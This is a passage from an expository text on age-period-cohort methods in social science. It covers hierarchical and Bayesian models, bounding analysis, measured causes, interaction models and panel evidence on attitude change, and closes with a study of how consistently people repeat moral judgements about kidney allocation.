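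In *Should age-period-cohort analysts accept innovation without scrutiny?* (2015), Bell and Jones answered that an effect can have a slope without being a perfectly straight line. They generated new data using irregular trends from their opponents' own simulations. The model again missed the cohort trend, showed a period trend that didn't exist and underestimated the effect of age.

Reither, Land and colleagues (2015), in *Clarifying hierarchical age–period–cohort models*, called these data contrived because the age and cohort trends were near mirror images and a simple curve explained 99.8% of the cohort trend. They argued that a careful analyst would have plotted the data and compared the fit of several models. A model with curves for age and cohort and no period effect fit best in 94 of 100 simulated datasets by one measure and 89 by another, and it recovered the true trends. They added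 that simulations can never invalidate a method without an algebraic proof.

They have a point about checking the data, and the full model was a poor choice here. But their simpler model succeeded because leaving out period assumes that its slope is zero, and Bell and Jones had made it zero in those datasets. An analyst could keep the same curves but replace the straight-line part of the cohort effect with a straight period trend, and the resulting model would have the same number of coefficients and fit exactly as well but give the wrong answer. As for proof, a single counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a method solves the problem in general. Luo and Hodges later supplied the algebra for models with one random effect.

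Bell and Jones (2017), in *The hierarchical age–period–cohort model*, applied the argument to real data. They reasoned that the model assigns trends to period because surveys span fewer years than their respondents' birth dates. The obesity surveys spanned 26 years, while the birth years spanned 95. If this explanation is right, the model should assign trends to cohort when the data span more survey years than birth years. To test this, they drew two samples from one simulated population. When the sample covered many birth years and few survey years, the model assigned the trend to period, which happened to be correct. When it covered few birth years and many survey years, the model assigned the same trend to cohort. They then returned to the health surveys, now extended to 2014, and reproduced the original period trend with the full data, but not in samples restricted to people born within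 ten years of each other.

The original conclusion about obesity may still be right. In their first reply, Reither and colleagues cited studies in which Americans' weight stayed fairly flat until about 1980 and then began to rise, a bend that would be hard for cohort effects to produce. Bell and Jones accepted this reasoning, although they pointed to a Danish study in which the bends matched cohorts better. This kind of evidence comes from curvature, which the data can identify, and does not depend on the hierarchical model. The surveys in the 2009 study began in 1976, too late to show the bend clearly.

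Bell and Jones recommend hierarchical models for studying fluctuations between years or cohorts when neither has a trend. In *A simulation study of Yang and Land's Hierarchical Age-Period-Cohort model*, they also consider these models useful when a researcher can assume that there is no period trend. The researcher can then add an explicit cohort slope, so that shrinkage no longer removes the cohort trend.

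### Bayesian smoothing

Bayesian methods combine the data with a *prior*, which states which effects are plausible before anyone sees the data. A common prior in age-period-cohort research is the *random walk*, under which each group's effect is probably close to the previous group's. For example, people born in 1971 should resemble those born in 1970. This is more believable than assuming that all effects are close to zero, and it gives smoother estimates when some groups are small.

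A random walk still selects a point on the solution line. It penalizes differences between neighbouring groups, so the penalty is larger for a steeper slope and for one that crosses more groups. If the penalty is equally strong for all three effects, the tolerance table gives (−0.1, 0.3, 0.2). The cohort slope shrinks less than under the intrinsic estimator because the penalty depends only on the steps between groups, not on how far the outermost groups lie from zero. With ten age groups and ten survey years, a random walk penalizes a cohort slope twice as much as a period slope of the same size, whereas a rule that penalizes the effects themselves does so about seven times as much.

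Matsumoto's simulations of 13 combinations of slopes allow a direct comparison of the random walk with two other priors. One, *ridge regression*, shrinks all the coefficients equally and gives results close to the intrinsic estimator's. The other treats age, period and cohort all as random effects, each with its own amount of shrinkage. The random walk came close to the true slopes in 10 of the 13 cases. The other two priors came close only in the 4 cases where the true cohort slope was zero.

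The random walk's score depends on how Matsumoto built the data. He added a small zigzag to every effect that had a slope and to no others, so the random walk could use curvature to tell which effects had slopes. Real effects don't have to follow that pattern. A steady decline in religious upbringing might produce a smooth cohort trend, while wars and recessions produce jagged period effects with no overall slope. The curvature would then wrongly suggest that the slope belonged to period rather than cohort. When all three effects had slopes, and therefore zigzags, the random walk failed in 3 cases out of 4. In one of those, the slopes cancelled completely, so no method could have found them in the data.

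A researcher can also use a prior openly, for example by stating that ageing probably lowers tolerance by between 0 and 0.1 points a year and giving evidence for that range. The answer still depends on the prior, but readers can see that prior and replace it with their own. It is riskier to leave smoothing software on its default settings and present the results as findings.

### Why a good fit settles nothing

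The table below shows the result of applying each method to the tolerance data. For the hierarchical model, the table lists the usual result, in which the cohort slope shrinks to zero.

| Method | a | p | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two neighbouring age groups equal | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Two neighbouring survey years equal | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Two neighbouring cohorts equal | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Smallest sum of squares, three slopes only | −0.03 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
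| Intrinsic estimator, all groups | −0.21 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Hierarchical model | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Random walk, equal smoothing | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

In every row, a + p is 0.2 and p + c is 0.5, so all seven answers fit the data perfectly. But the estimated cohort effect ranges from no lasting difference to half a point per birth year. In some rows people become more tolerant as they age, and in others they become less tolerant.

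Some measures of fit, such as the AIC and BIC that Reither and colleagues used, also penalize a model for having more coefficients. They can help an analyst decide whether an effect has enough curvature to include, but they can't assign a slope, because a model with straight lines for age and cohort has as many coefficients as one with straight lines for age and period, and fits just as well. In their first obesity paper, Bell and Jones calculated a related statistic for these two models, using simulated data in which the cohort trend was real. The correct model averaged 13,681.6 and the incorrect one 13,675.8. Lower values are better, so a researcher relying on the statistic would have narrowly chosen the incorrect model.

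Agreement between methods is weak evidence too. The developers of the intrinsic estimator found that its vocabulary results were "quite similar" to those of a hierarchical model. A page on these methods from Columbia University's school of public health cites such comparisons as confirmation that the estimator is robust. But both methods tend to shrink the cohort slope, so they can agree and both be wrong. In Matsumoto's simulations, for example, ridge regression and the random-effects model failed in the same nine cases.

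### Recognizing a hidden constraint

Conflicting results are common in this field. *Clarifying assumptions in age-period-cohort analyses and validating results* (Masters and Powers, 2020) traces many of them to researchers who didn't state their assumptions or check their results thoroughly. A reader can often find the unstated assumption without redoing the analysis.

An article that shows separate rising or falling curves for age, period and cohort must contain an assumption about at least one slope. If the text doesn't state the assumption, the method probably supplied it. Terms such as "intrinsic estimator", "ridge regression", "partial least squares", "cross-classified" and "random effects" can help locate it, as can a difference in grouping, such as single years of age alongside five-year cohorts or named generations.

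A flat cohort curve is suspect if it comes from a hierarchical model and the surveys span far fewer years than the respondents' birth dates, because shrinkage then tends to produce a flat curve even when cohorts really differ. The finding is more credible if it holds under a different grouping, coding scheme or choice of random effects.

Some studies report effects that their models don't include. *Current practice in the modelling of Age, Period and Cohort effects* (Bell and Jones, 2014) describes an analysis of more than 800,000 voting records that included survey year and birth year but not age, yet reported evidence of period, cohort and ageing effects. A study of body weight left out birth year and said it wouldn't focus on cohorts, but then claimed that successive cohorts were becoming overweight earlier in life. Bell and Jones contrast these with a study of volunteering in Britain,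 which left out period, explained why earlier research supported doing so, and reported only age and cohort effects. Its conclusions could still be wrong, but readers can see that they depend on the assumption that period had no effect.

Readers can also move published slopes along the solution line by adding the same number to the age and cohort slopes and subtracting it from the period slope. If the article offers no evidence against the resulting alternatives except the model's output or fit, its conclusion comes from the constraint.

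## Bounds, measured causes, and cohort effects as interactions

Researchers who use the intrinsic estimator or hierarchical models let the method set their assumptions. Others choose an assumption themselves and state it, so that readers can dispute it. They may set limits on the slopes, or measure the causes that age, date and birth year stand for. Some also reject the usual definition of a cohort effect.

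### Reporting a range

Fosse and Winship set out *bounding analysis* in *Bounding Analyses of Age-Period-Cohort Effects*. From the data alone, the researcher first estimates the curvature of each effect and the sums a + p and p + c, which determine the solution line. The researcher then adds assumptions about the sign, size or shape of the effects. Each assumption rules out part of the line, and the researcher reports the slopes that remain.

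In the tolerance table, a + p is 0.2 points a year and p + c is 0.5. If ageing does not make people more tolerant, a is at most 0, so p must be at least 0.2. If later cohorts are also no less tolerant than earlier ones, c is at least 0, so p can't be more than 0.5. That leaves a between −0.3 and 0, p between 0.2 and 0.5, and c between 0 and 0.3.

Under these assumptions, period effects raised tolerance by 6 to 15 points over the 30 years of surveys. The lasting difference between people born in 1940 and people born in 2000 could be anywhere from 0 to 18 points. There may be no cohort trend, so a forecast that relied on generational replacement would go beyond the evidence. The ranges are linked. If p is 0.5, for example, a must be −0.3 and c must be 0.

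Other assumptions give other ranges:

| Assumption | a | p | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ageing does not raise tolerance | 0 or less | 0.2 or more | 0.3 or less |
| Ageing does not raise tolerance, and later cohorts are not less tolerant | −0.3 to 0 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.3 |
| Neither ageing nor the times lower tolerance | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Ageing changes tolerance by at most 0.1 points a year, up or down | −0.1 to 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.4 |

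If neither ageing nor the times lower tolerance, the cohort trend is certain and the period trend is not, which reverses the earlier conclusion. The assumption in the last row may be the easiest to defend. A researcher who doesn't know whether ageing raises or lowers tolerance, but doubts that it matters much, can conclude that both the times and later birth raised tolerance.

The same reasoning applies to Downey's scale of conservative answers. People born in the same year became about 0.8 points less conservative per decade, and in recent surveys people ten years older were about 2.2 points more conservative. If ageing does not make people more liberal and later cohorts are not more conservative, period effects made Americans between 0.8 and 3 points less conservative per decade. Under the same assumptions, ageing made them between 0 and 2.2 points more conservative per decade, so it may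 have had no effect.

Sometimes no part of the line satisfies all the assumptions, which means at least one of them is false. Sampling error widens the ranges. If each of the two sums could be wrong by 0.1, the range for p under the second row's assumptions grows from 0.2–0.5 to 0.1–0.6.

### From a curve to a number

Theories about ageing rarely mention straight-line slopes. A researcher is more likely to believe that something never falls with age, or that it rises until a certain age and then falls. Fosse and Winship show how curvature turns such a belief into a number. The data identify how far the age effect departs from its straight line at each age. In their illustration, the departures change as follows from one five-year age group to the next:

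| Ages compared | Change in the departure from the line | Change in the whole age effect if the slope is 2 per age group |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 20 | +5 | +7 |
| 20 to 25 | +2 | +4 |
| 25 to 30 | +1 | +3 |
| 30 to 35 | −1 | +1 |
| 35 to 40 | −2 | 0 |
| 40 to 45 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| 45 to 50 | −1.5 | +0.5 |

The whole age effect is the straight line plus the departures from it. If the age effect never falls, the line must rise at least as fast as the departures drop at their steepest, which is 2 points between ages 35 and 40. The slope is therefore at least 2 points per five-year age group, or 0.4 points a year.

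Suppose a researcher instead assumes that the effect never falls before 30 and never rises after 30. The smallest change before 30 is +1, so the slope can't be below −1 per age group. The largest change after 30 is −1, so the slope can't be above 1. Fosse and Winship similarly assumed that the age effect on American homicide rates rises during adolescence and falls after young adulthood. This left narrow ranges for the period and cohort effects. They then assumed that the period effect did not fall during the crack epidemic of the late 1980s, which reduced the ranges almost to single values.

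A curve can be just as decisive for tolerance. In the earlier example, the age effect was 2 points above its straight line at age 20, 4 below it at 40 and 2 above it at 60. If ageing never raises tolerance, the straight line must fall by at least 6 points between 40 and 60 to cancel the curve's rise, so its slope a is at most −0.3 points a year. If later cohorts are also no less tolerant than earlier ones, the only solution is a = −0.3, p = 0.5 and c = 0.

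That precision depends on a single step in the curve. If the true rise between 40 and 60 were 4 points, p could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.5. If sampling error made the rise look like 7 points, no solution would satisfy both assumptions, and the researcher might wrongly reject one of them. Fosse and Winship suggest smoothing the curves first when they contain implausibly sharp jumps.

### Working mothers, and whose theory to use

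Rohrer (2025), in *Thinking Clearly About Age, Period, and Cohort Effects*, demonstrates bounding analysis on attitudes toward working mothers in the German General Social Survey. As her introduction in the LIFE Newsletter explains, a researcher might assume that an outcome falls with age overall, or only after a certain age. Assuming it never rises after a certain age often narrows the range considerably, because the assumption combines with the curvature. The researcher then plots a band of possible paths for each effect instead of a single curve. *A Bounding Approach to Age–Period–Cohort Analysis* uses the method to examine whether changes in Germans' concern about crime were really period effects.

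It can be hard to choose an assumption about how ageing affects a value such as approval of working mothers. Approval might fall with age if people come to prefer the family arrangements they grew up with, or rise if they see their own children do well in daycare. An assumption limited to later life may be easier to defend than one about all of adulthood, but it may also rule out less.

Some assumptions are what other researchers want to test. Fosse and Winship illustrate their method with political ideology, and suggest it might be reasonable to assume that people become less liberal as they age. A study of whether ageing makes people conservative can't start from that assumption.

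Personality research has a similar dispute. Roemer and colleagues assumed that traits change in a particular direction with age, and on that basis found period-related increases in extraversion, openness and conscientiousness. They concluded that some supposed cohort differences may be period effects. Replication Index's *Personality Development is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) denies that data from a large German panel show any ageing effects in adult personality, and attributes the patterns to generational differences and historical change. But the post points out that change within a panel mixes ageing with period effects, so attributing all of that change to history is also an assumption.

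Winship and Fosse, in *Age-Period-Cohort Analysis: A Way Forward*, accept that the identification problem is unsolvable and that every bound needs a theoretical justification. In their experience, plausible assumptions often give ranges narrow enough to be nearly as useful as single estimates. That may be true of homicide or death rates, where researchers know a good deal about the effect of age, but it is less likely for moral attitudes, since researchers often disagree about even the direction of that effect.

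When theories conflict, a researcher can report how strong an effect would have to be to overturn each conclusion. In the tolerance example, period effects raised tolerance unless ageing raises it by at least 0.2 points a year, or 6 points between ages 20 and 50. Being born later raised tolerance unless ageing lowers it by at least 0.3 points a year. Readers can compare these thresholds with other evidence about ageing.

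An assumption that holds for individuals may not hold for a cohort's average. The Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research's *Suessmilch Lecture* (2018) argues that age-period-cohort models are almost certainly wrong when members of a population differ and selection changes who remains in each cohort. The longer lives of Europe's postmaterialists are one example. A researcher who assumes that ageing does not raise tolerance therefore has to check whether tolerant people also live longer, and correct for it if they do.

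### Measuring the causes

Researchers can avoid guessing at a slope if they measure what produces it. The simplest way is to replace age, period or cohort with a *proxy variable*. In a 1977 study of women's employment, for example, George Farkas used the unemployment rate instead of the year. This assumes that the year affects women's employment only through the unemployment rate.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to the Identification of Age–Period–Cohort Models* (Winship and Harding, 2008) extended this to several causes at once, some of which may depend on more than one of the three variables. It drew on Judea Pearl's work on causation. In one of his examples, an unmeasured trait might lead people both to smoke and to develop cancer, so comparing smokers with nonsmokers could be misleading. But if smoking causes cancer only through tar in the lungs, a researcher can estimate how much tar smoking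 deposits, then how much that tar raises the risk of cancer among people who smoke the same amount. Multiplying the two gives the effect of smoking on cancer risk.

To separate age, period and cohort effects, a researcher needs a complete set of measured causes for only one of the three. Suppose period affects tolerance only through sympathetic news coverage, which an index measures. A regression can then include age, birth year and, in place of the survey year, the index. As long as the index doesn't change in a straight line over time, the regression has a single solution. The invented figures below show why.

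| Decade | Rise in the coverage index | Rise in the average score of 20-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 10 | 5 |
| 2000–2010 | 20 | 7 |
| 2010–2020 | 0 | 3 |

Every 10 extra points of coverage go with 2 extra points of tolerance. Coverage didn't change in the 2010s, but 20-year-olds' scores still rose by 3 points. If coverage is the only period influence, that rise must come from being born later, so c is 0.3 a year. Coverage rose by 30 points over the three decades, which added 6 points of tolerance, so p averages 0.2 a year. If cohorts gained 0.2 points a year on average, as in the original table, a must be 0.

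This was possible because the coverage was uneven. If the index had risen by 10 points every decade, it would have given the same information as the calendar year, and the regression would have had no unique solution.

Omitting a cause can be very misleading. Suppose the growth of cities also raised everyone's tolerance by a steady 0.1 points a year. The true slopes would be −0.1 for age, 0.3 for period and 0.2 for cohort, but the figures would look the same, so the researcher would still report 0, 0.2 and 0.3. Checking for unexplained ups and downs between survey years wouldn't reveal the omitted cause, because its effect follows a straight line.

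The check is stronger if the researcher measures causes for all three variables and leaves age, year and birth year out of the final equation. If the measured causes fail to explain a trend, adding age, year and birth year back will improve the fit. Even then, the check could miss omitted trends that cancel out, such as equal age and cohort trends combined with a period trend of the same size in the opposite direction.

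### Why some Americans felt ignored by officials

Winship and Harding tried their approach on political alienation. Their data came from 1,705 married white men aged 29 to 56, surveyed in six presidential election years between 1956 and 1980. The men said whether they agreed that public officials don't care much what people like them think.

The first model assumed that period affected alienation only through employment, age only through church attendance, and cohort only through education. Adding categories for age, year and birth year greatly improved its predictions of alienation, so the model had missed important causes. A second model added Watergate, the president's party, the unemployment rate and the size of each birth cohort, and allowed some causes to affect others. Adding the categories to this model did not significantly improve its predictions.

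The researchers used the second model to compare men born in 1936–1939 and surveyed in 1976 with men born in 1908–1911 and surveyed in 1960. On the model's scale, the difference in period raised alienation by 0.89. Birth cohort lowered it by 0.16, almost entirely because the later cohort was better educated, and age made almost no difference. Estimates of the cohort effect from seven other models ranged from −0.59 to 1.09 for the same comparison.

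Passing the test doesn't prove that the named causes are right. The model attributes 0.36 of the period effect, or two fifths of it, to the president's party. Winship and Harding coded only 1956 and 1960 as years with a Republican president, but Gerald Ford, a Republican, was president during the 1976 survey. Since both groups of men answered under Republican presidents, the president's party can't explain any of the difference between them.

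The variable separates the last two surveys of the Eisenhower years from all the later ones, so anything else that changed between 1960 and 1964 would fit just as well. The Watergate variable separates 1976 and 1980 from the earlier surveys, so it would also pick up lasting effects of the Vietnam War. A large period effect is still plausible, since models that left out cohort or age estimated it at 0.84 and 0.74, but the test can't confirm the explanation for it.

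Winship and Harding also considered what would happen if they had wrongly left out a pathway from birth year to church attendance. They could no longer divide the effect that runs through church attendance among age, period and cohort. That effect is only 0.06 in total, so if all three shares have the same sign, the period effect must still be between 0.85 and 0.90. If the shares can have different signs, the size of the period effect has no limit.

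Their study shows the risk of relying on theory alone. Joan Kahn and William Mason had analyzed similar data in 1987 and rejected a model in which the oldest cohort was the most alienated, because they knew of no reason why it should be. Winship and Harding pointed out that older cohorts had less education, which could explain it. Researchers who set bounds can make the same kind of mistake if they rule out a slope only because they haven't thought of a cause for it.

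In *Gender Role Attitudes in Germany, 1982-2016*, Lois applied the mechanism approach to 26,389 answers from nine rounds of the survey program that Rohrer used. Age, period and cohort each had a separate effect. In western Germany, the estimated trend toward more egalitarian attitudes stopped among later-born men. If the model doesn't include the right causes, its cohort slope could be wrong, and the trend may only have slowed.

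Researchers will often be unable to list all the causes of a change in values. To use this approach on American attitudes to same-sex relationships, a researcher would need to measure every important way the passing years changed those attitudes, or do the same for ageing or birth year. The dates of court rulings are known, but surveys rarely record what respondents watched or which of their friends came out to them.

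### Using a measured cause as a limit

An incomplete list can still supply a bound. Fosse and Winship show this with vocabulary scores from the General Social Survey for white, American-born men aged 30 and over. On their model's scale, the age and period slopes summed to −0.122, and the period and cohort slopes summed to 0.384. They argued that the age slope should not be negative because the test measures accumulated knowledge. If so, the period slope is at most −0.122 and the cohort slope is at least 0.506, with no upper limit on the cohort slope.

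They then used years of education as a measured cause and got a cohort slope of 0.888. The sociologist Norval Glenn had argued that later cohorts watched more television and read fewer newspapers, which reduced their vocabulary. Since the model leaves this out, Fosse and Winship treated 0.888 as the highest plausible value. The remaining ranges were:

| Slope | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0 | 0.382 |
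| Period | −0.504 | −0.122 |
| Cohort | 0.506 | 0.888 |

They concluded that cohort differences were the main reason vocabulary changed. The lower limit is easier to defend than the upper one. Earlier in the same review, Fosse and Winship list television among the period influences on vocabulary. If television reduced everyone's reading in the same years, that is no reason to think the cohort estimate of 0.888 is too high. The estimate of a + p was also not significantly different from zero, so allowing for sampling error would widen the ranges.

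### Cohort effects as interactions

In *The Age-Period-Cohort-Interaction Model*, Luo and Hodges argue that researchers have been trying to estimate the wrong thing. They define a cohort effect as an interaction between age and period, based on Ryder's account of how cohorts come to differ. In that account, an event sets cohorts apart only if it affects people of different ages differently and the effects last. The usual model instead adds a cohort effect to separate age and period effects, so it allows cohorts to differ even when events affect all ages in the same way.

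They also object that the usual model treats each cohort's effect as constant for life. Growing up during the civil rights movement might affect people's politics strongly at 25 and hardly at all at 60, or the effect might grow as they age.

Their model is:

answer = constant + age effect + period effect + cell term

The cell term shows how far the people of a given age in a given year differ from what their age and the year would predict. A cohort's effect is the set of cell terms along its diagonal in the Lexis table. The researcher first tests whether the cell terms improve the model, then looks for cohorts whose terms stand out. The average of a cohort's terms shows whether the cohort is generally above or below the prediction, and their trend along the diagonal shows whether the difference grows or shrinks with age.

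Luo and Hodges applied this to American women's participation in the labor force from 1990 to 2017. White women born around 1950 to 1960 participated more than their age and the year would predict, and those born around 1965 to 1980 participated less. Both gaps widened as the women got older. Few cohorts of Black women differed much from the prediction. A model with one fixed effect per cohort could not have shown the gaps widening.

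However, the model can miss a steady trend across cohorts, which is a serious weakness for anyone studying how values change. In the tolerance table, scores fall by exactly 0.3 points for each year of age and rise by 0.5 for each calendar year, so every cell term is zero and the model finds no cohort effects. It would give the same result if ageing had no effect and every cohort were more tolerant than the one before.

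Luo and Hodges reply to this kind of criticism that their model isn't meant to recover separate, additive cohort effects, because they reject that definition. But their model can also miss cohort effects of the kind Ryder described. Suppose schools teach tolerance a little better every year, so that each year's school leavers are 0.3 points more tolerant than the previous year's. Adults are unaffected, and everyone keeps the values they left school with. The change affects only the young, and its effects last. Yet the average score is:

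constant + 0.3 × birth year = constant + 0.3 × year − 0.3 × age

There is no interaction, so the test finds no cohort effect. The model can detect this process only if the process speeds up, slows down or reverses. Luo and Hodges treat an interaction as necessary for a cohort effect, but the example has a lasting difference between cohorts without any interaction.

The choice of cohort as the interaction also rests on theory, because a model could treat age or period as the interaction of the other two and fit the data equally well, as Luo and Hodges acknowledge. Their choice suits questions about whether a particular cohort departs from a general pattern. It could help show whether people who came of age during a war still have unusual views decades later, but it can't show whether a steady rise in tolerance comes from period or cohort effects.

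### Describing the table

Ryder advised describing cohorts without separating the three effects. Fosse builds on this advice to summarize the whole Lexis table. His full model adds curvature to the two identified sums, and he displays the results as a heat map that shows where a trend speeds up or reverses.

Ryder wanted researchers to follow cohorts through time in this way because he thought snapshots created "the illusion of immutable structure". Fosse presents his method as a supplement to models of separate effects.

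Following Ryder, Fosse calls the change within cohorts "life-cycle change" and the change between cohorts at the same age "social change". The first is a + p and the second is p + c, so the labels can still mislead because both quantities include the period effect. In the tolerance table, "life-cycle change" is +0.2 points a year, even if ageing lowers tolerance by 0.3 points a year. It is safer to write that people born in the same year became more tolerant over time. Researchers who disagree about the effect of ageing can still agree on that statement, so it belongs in a report before any bounds.

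## Using panels to tell lasting change from noise

A cohort's average can stay the same even when many of its members change their answers. If 60% of people born in the 1960s accept same-sex relations in two surveys four years apart, perhaps nobody changed their answer, or perhaps a fifth of them did and the switches in each direction cancelled out. A panel can distinguish these cases, and with three or more rounds of interviews, called *waves*, it can also show whether a change lasted. It still can't show how much of a lasting change is due to ageing and how much to period effects.

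Any forecast based on a generation gap depends partly on whether changes in adults' views last. If adults keep changing their views in lasting ways, young people's current answers are a poorer guide to the future.

### Two models and a third wave

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compare two accounts of how someone answers the same question year after year. In the *active updating model*, people adjust their previous answer in response to what has happened since. The adjusted answer becomes the new starting point, so changes tend to last. In the *settled dispositions model*, each person has a baseline that formed before the study began. News, mood or a misread question can move one answer away from the baseline without affecting later ones.

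Take a group of people whose tolerance scores rose from 50 in wave 1 to 60 in wave 2. Both models can explain the rise, but they predict different scores for wave 3. Active updating predicts 60. Settled dispositions predicts 55, because the first score may have been unusually low or the second unusually high, and the midpoint is the best guess at the baseline. Kiley and Vaisey combine the two predictions in one equation:

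wave 3 answer = constant + β × (φ × wave 2 answer + (1 − φ) × wave 1 answer)

The number φ (phi) is the weight on the more recent answer. It is 0.5 if people have settled dispositions, and it moves toward 1 as more of the change lasts. The number β (beta) measures how well the earlier answers predict the third at all, and it is zero if people answer at random. With β at 1 and the constant at zero, the example works out as follows:

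| Average score in wave 3 | φ | Share of the 10-point rise that lasted |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 0.5 | None |
| 56 | 0.6 | One fifth |
| 58 | 0.8 | Three fifths |
| 60 | 1 | All |

Kiley and Vaisey give an example from the General Social Survey, which asks whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of 2,259 people who answered three times, 257 gave different answers in the first two waves. An analyst with only those two waves might report that 11% of Americans had changed their minds. If everyone instead had a settled disposition, these people's wave 3 answers would match wave 1 as often as wave 2, so about 129 of the 257 would have repeated their new answer, compared with the 147 who did.

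Kiley and Vaisey count the extra 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, as evidence of lasting change, which is probably too few. If everyone who made a lasting change kept the new answer, and half of the others happened to repeat it, then 37 people made a lasting change, since 37 plus half of the remaining 220 makes 147. Even by this estimate, about six in seven of the apparent changes were noise. "Noise" here includes both mistakes in reading or recording an answer and real changes of opinion that soon wore off, which the method can't tell apart.

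### What four-year panels found

The General Social Survey ran three overlapping panels between 2006 and 2014, each interviewing its members three times over four years. Kiley and Vaisey applied their test to 183 questions about attitudes and behavior and found no evidence of active updating for 75 of them. For most of the questions, φ was between 0.5 and 0.6. By their count, lasting change never involved more than 5% of the sample. Even if that figure were doubled, as the abortion example suggests, lasting change would still be uncommon.

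Some of the exceptions don't involve values. Confidence in the executive branch of the federal government had the highest φ. In the one panel where the presidency changed hands between the first two waves, φ was 0.95, but by the second wave people were judging a different president.

All six questions about gay rights showed active updating, which Kiley and Vaisey attribute to the prominence of the issue and the shift among political leaders. The question on same-sex marriage is weaker evidence because the survey left out the word "should" in those years, so some respondents may have described the law rather than given their opinion. This omission is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, since the other five questions also showed active updating.

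The results only partly support Mannheim's idea that early impressions go deepest. Of the 108 questions with some updating, 14 showed more updating among younger adults, 8 showed more among older adults, and 86 showed no consistent difference. For political ideology and trust in other people, there was no evidence of updating after age 30. But the survey's youngest respondents were 18, so many of their views could have settled before they were first surveyed.

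A second paper, Vaisey and Kiley's *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (2021), analyzed each of the three panels separately, giving 536 sets of answers to the same 183 questions. It also changed the method to use the pattern of answers across all three waves rather than only predict the last one. A version of the settled dispositions model did better in 71% of cases and a version of active updating in 16%, with no clear winner in the rest. Active updating did better in all three panels on only three questions: reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home. The gun question is a useful check on the method, because a gun usually stays in the house after someone buys it.

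Both tests can classify a population as settled despite a large, permanent period effect if that effect is the same for everyone, because they detect only changes in people relative to one another. If everyone became 5 points more tolerant and stayed that way, the constant in Kiley and Vaisey's equation would absorb the rise and φ would still be 0.5. The later method likewise lets the average move between waves without counting this as updating.

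This may be why one of their conclusions fits badly with other evidence. They found little updating on marijuana and inferred that cohort replacement had driven the recent change in opinion. Yet in Pew's surveys, support for legalization among Baby Boomers almost tripled between 1990 and 2015, which replacement can't explain. Much of that rise may have happened outside the panel years, or people's opinions may have shifted together.

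Vaisey and Kiley also tried a stricter model, in which nobody updates and the average stays the same. By the usual standards, it fit 83% of cases acceptably and 53% well. But answers to the survey's questions change by only 0.34 points a year on average, or about 1.4 points over four years. The abortion question had about 750 respondents per panel, and the sampling error for a group that size is nearly as large as the four-year change. A change too slow for these panels to detect could still add up to 14 points in 40 years.

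### Longer panels, and how much people change

Four years may also be too short to detect change in individuals. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, used 428 measures of attitudes, values and similar traits from six long-running panels in five countries. The model gives each person their own starting level and steady rate of change, so early experience matters but people can keep changing throughout adulthood. Lersch found strong evidence that they do, but the lasting changes were small compared with the stable differences between people, and answers also fluctuated a great deal from year to year.

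Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues give more detail in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*. Lersch's panels followed people for between 3 and 36 years. His model fit best on 297 of the 428 measures, the settled dispositions model on 112, and the active updating model on none. On average, people changed by about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. Someone who started in the middle of the population and moved in one direction at that pace for 50 years would end up ahead of about 64% of it, if nobody else moved.

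Edelmann and colleagues argue that the two sides disagree less than they appear to. Kiley and Vaisey also found some lasting change on most questions, and both studies found that it was small. Whether a test detects any change depends on the number of people, the length of the panel and the number of answer options. Edelmann and colleagues therefore propose measuring how much people change, instead of sorting questions by whether they show any change.

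One measure divides the variation in answers into stable differences between people, steady change within people, and fluctuation. For a typical question, the shares might be 62%, 6% and 32%. The measure leaves out the fluctuation and calculates change as a share of the rest, here 6 ÷ (62 + 6), or about 9%. Across 609 questions from seven panels, the median was 9.4% and the highest was 26%. Views on gender roles and civil liberties were near the bottom, and life satisfaction and confidence in particular leaders were near the top. A revised version of *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* covers 610 questions and again finds that change is common but explains little of the difference between people.

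Edelmann and colleagues infer from results like these that societies change more through cohort replacement than through current conditions, but the measure can't support that inference by itself. Suppose that people's tolerance scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and that everyone's score rises steadily by 10 points during a 20-year panel, with no replacement. The rise contributes a variance of only about 8 (10² ÷ 12), compared with 400 (20²) from the differences between people, so change makes up 2% of the total even though the whole population has become more tolerant. To find out how much replacement contributed, researchers have to compare averages, as Firebaugh's method does. On same-sex relations, that comparison attributed most of the rise after 1991 to change within cohorts.

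Long panels can help test whether the life events that often come with age change people's values. *Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations* (Keskintürk, 2024) used four panels from Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom to test six events (marriage, a first child, the end of a marriage, a first job, unemployment and retirement) on 40 measures of political attitudes. None of the events had a substantive influence, although people often suppose that adults become more conservative because they marry, have children and settle into work. The study compared how people's answers changed after an event with how other people's answers changed over the same years, which removes any period effect that both groups shared.

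That result gives researchers using bounding analysis some reason to assume a small age slope for political attitudes in those countries. It doesn't rule out effects of ageing that don't depend on these events, because the people in the comparison groups were ageing too.

### Judgements that change within days

AI developers who learn from people's choices face the same problem on a much shorter timescale, and they usually record each person's judgement only once. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The descriptions listed eight facts about each patient, such as the years of life a transplant would add, how many dependent children they had and any violent crimes they had committed. Participants judged 60 pairs per session, in up to five sessions within about two weeks. Six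 of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the layout changed so that people wouldn't recognize them. The analysis covers the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

When shown the same pair repeatedly, people departed from their own most common choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Someone who flipped a coin on each of ten showings would do so about 38% of the time, so the least stable judgements were about halfway to random. People were most consistent when nearly all the facts favored one patient.

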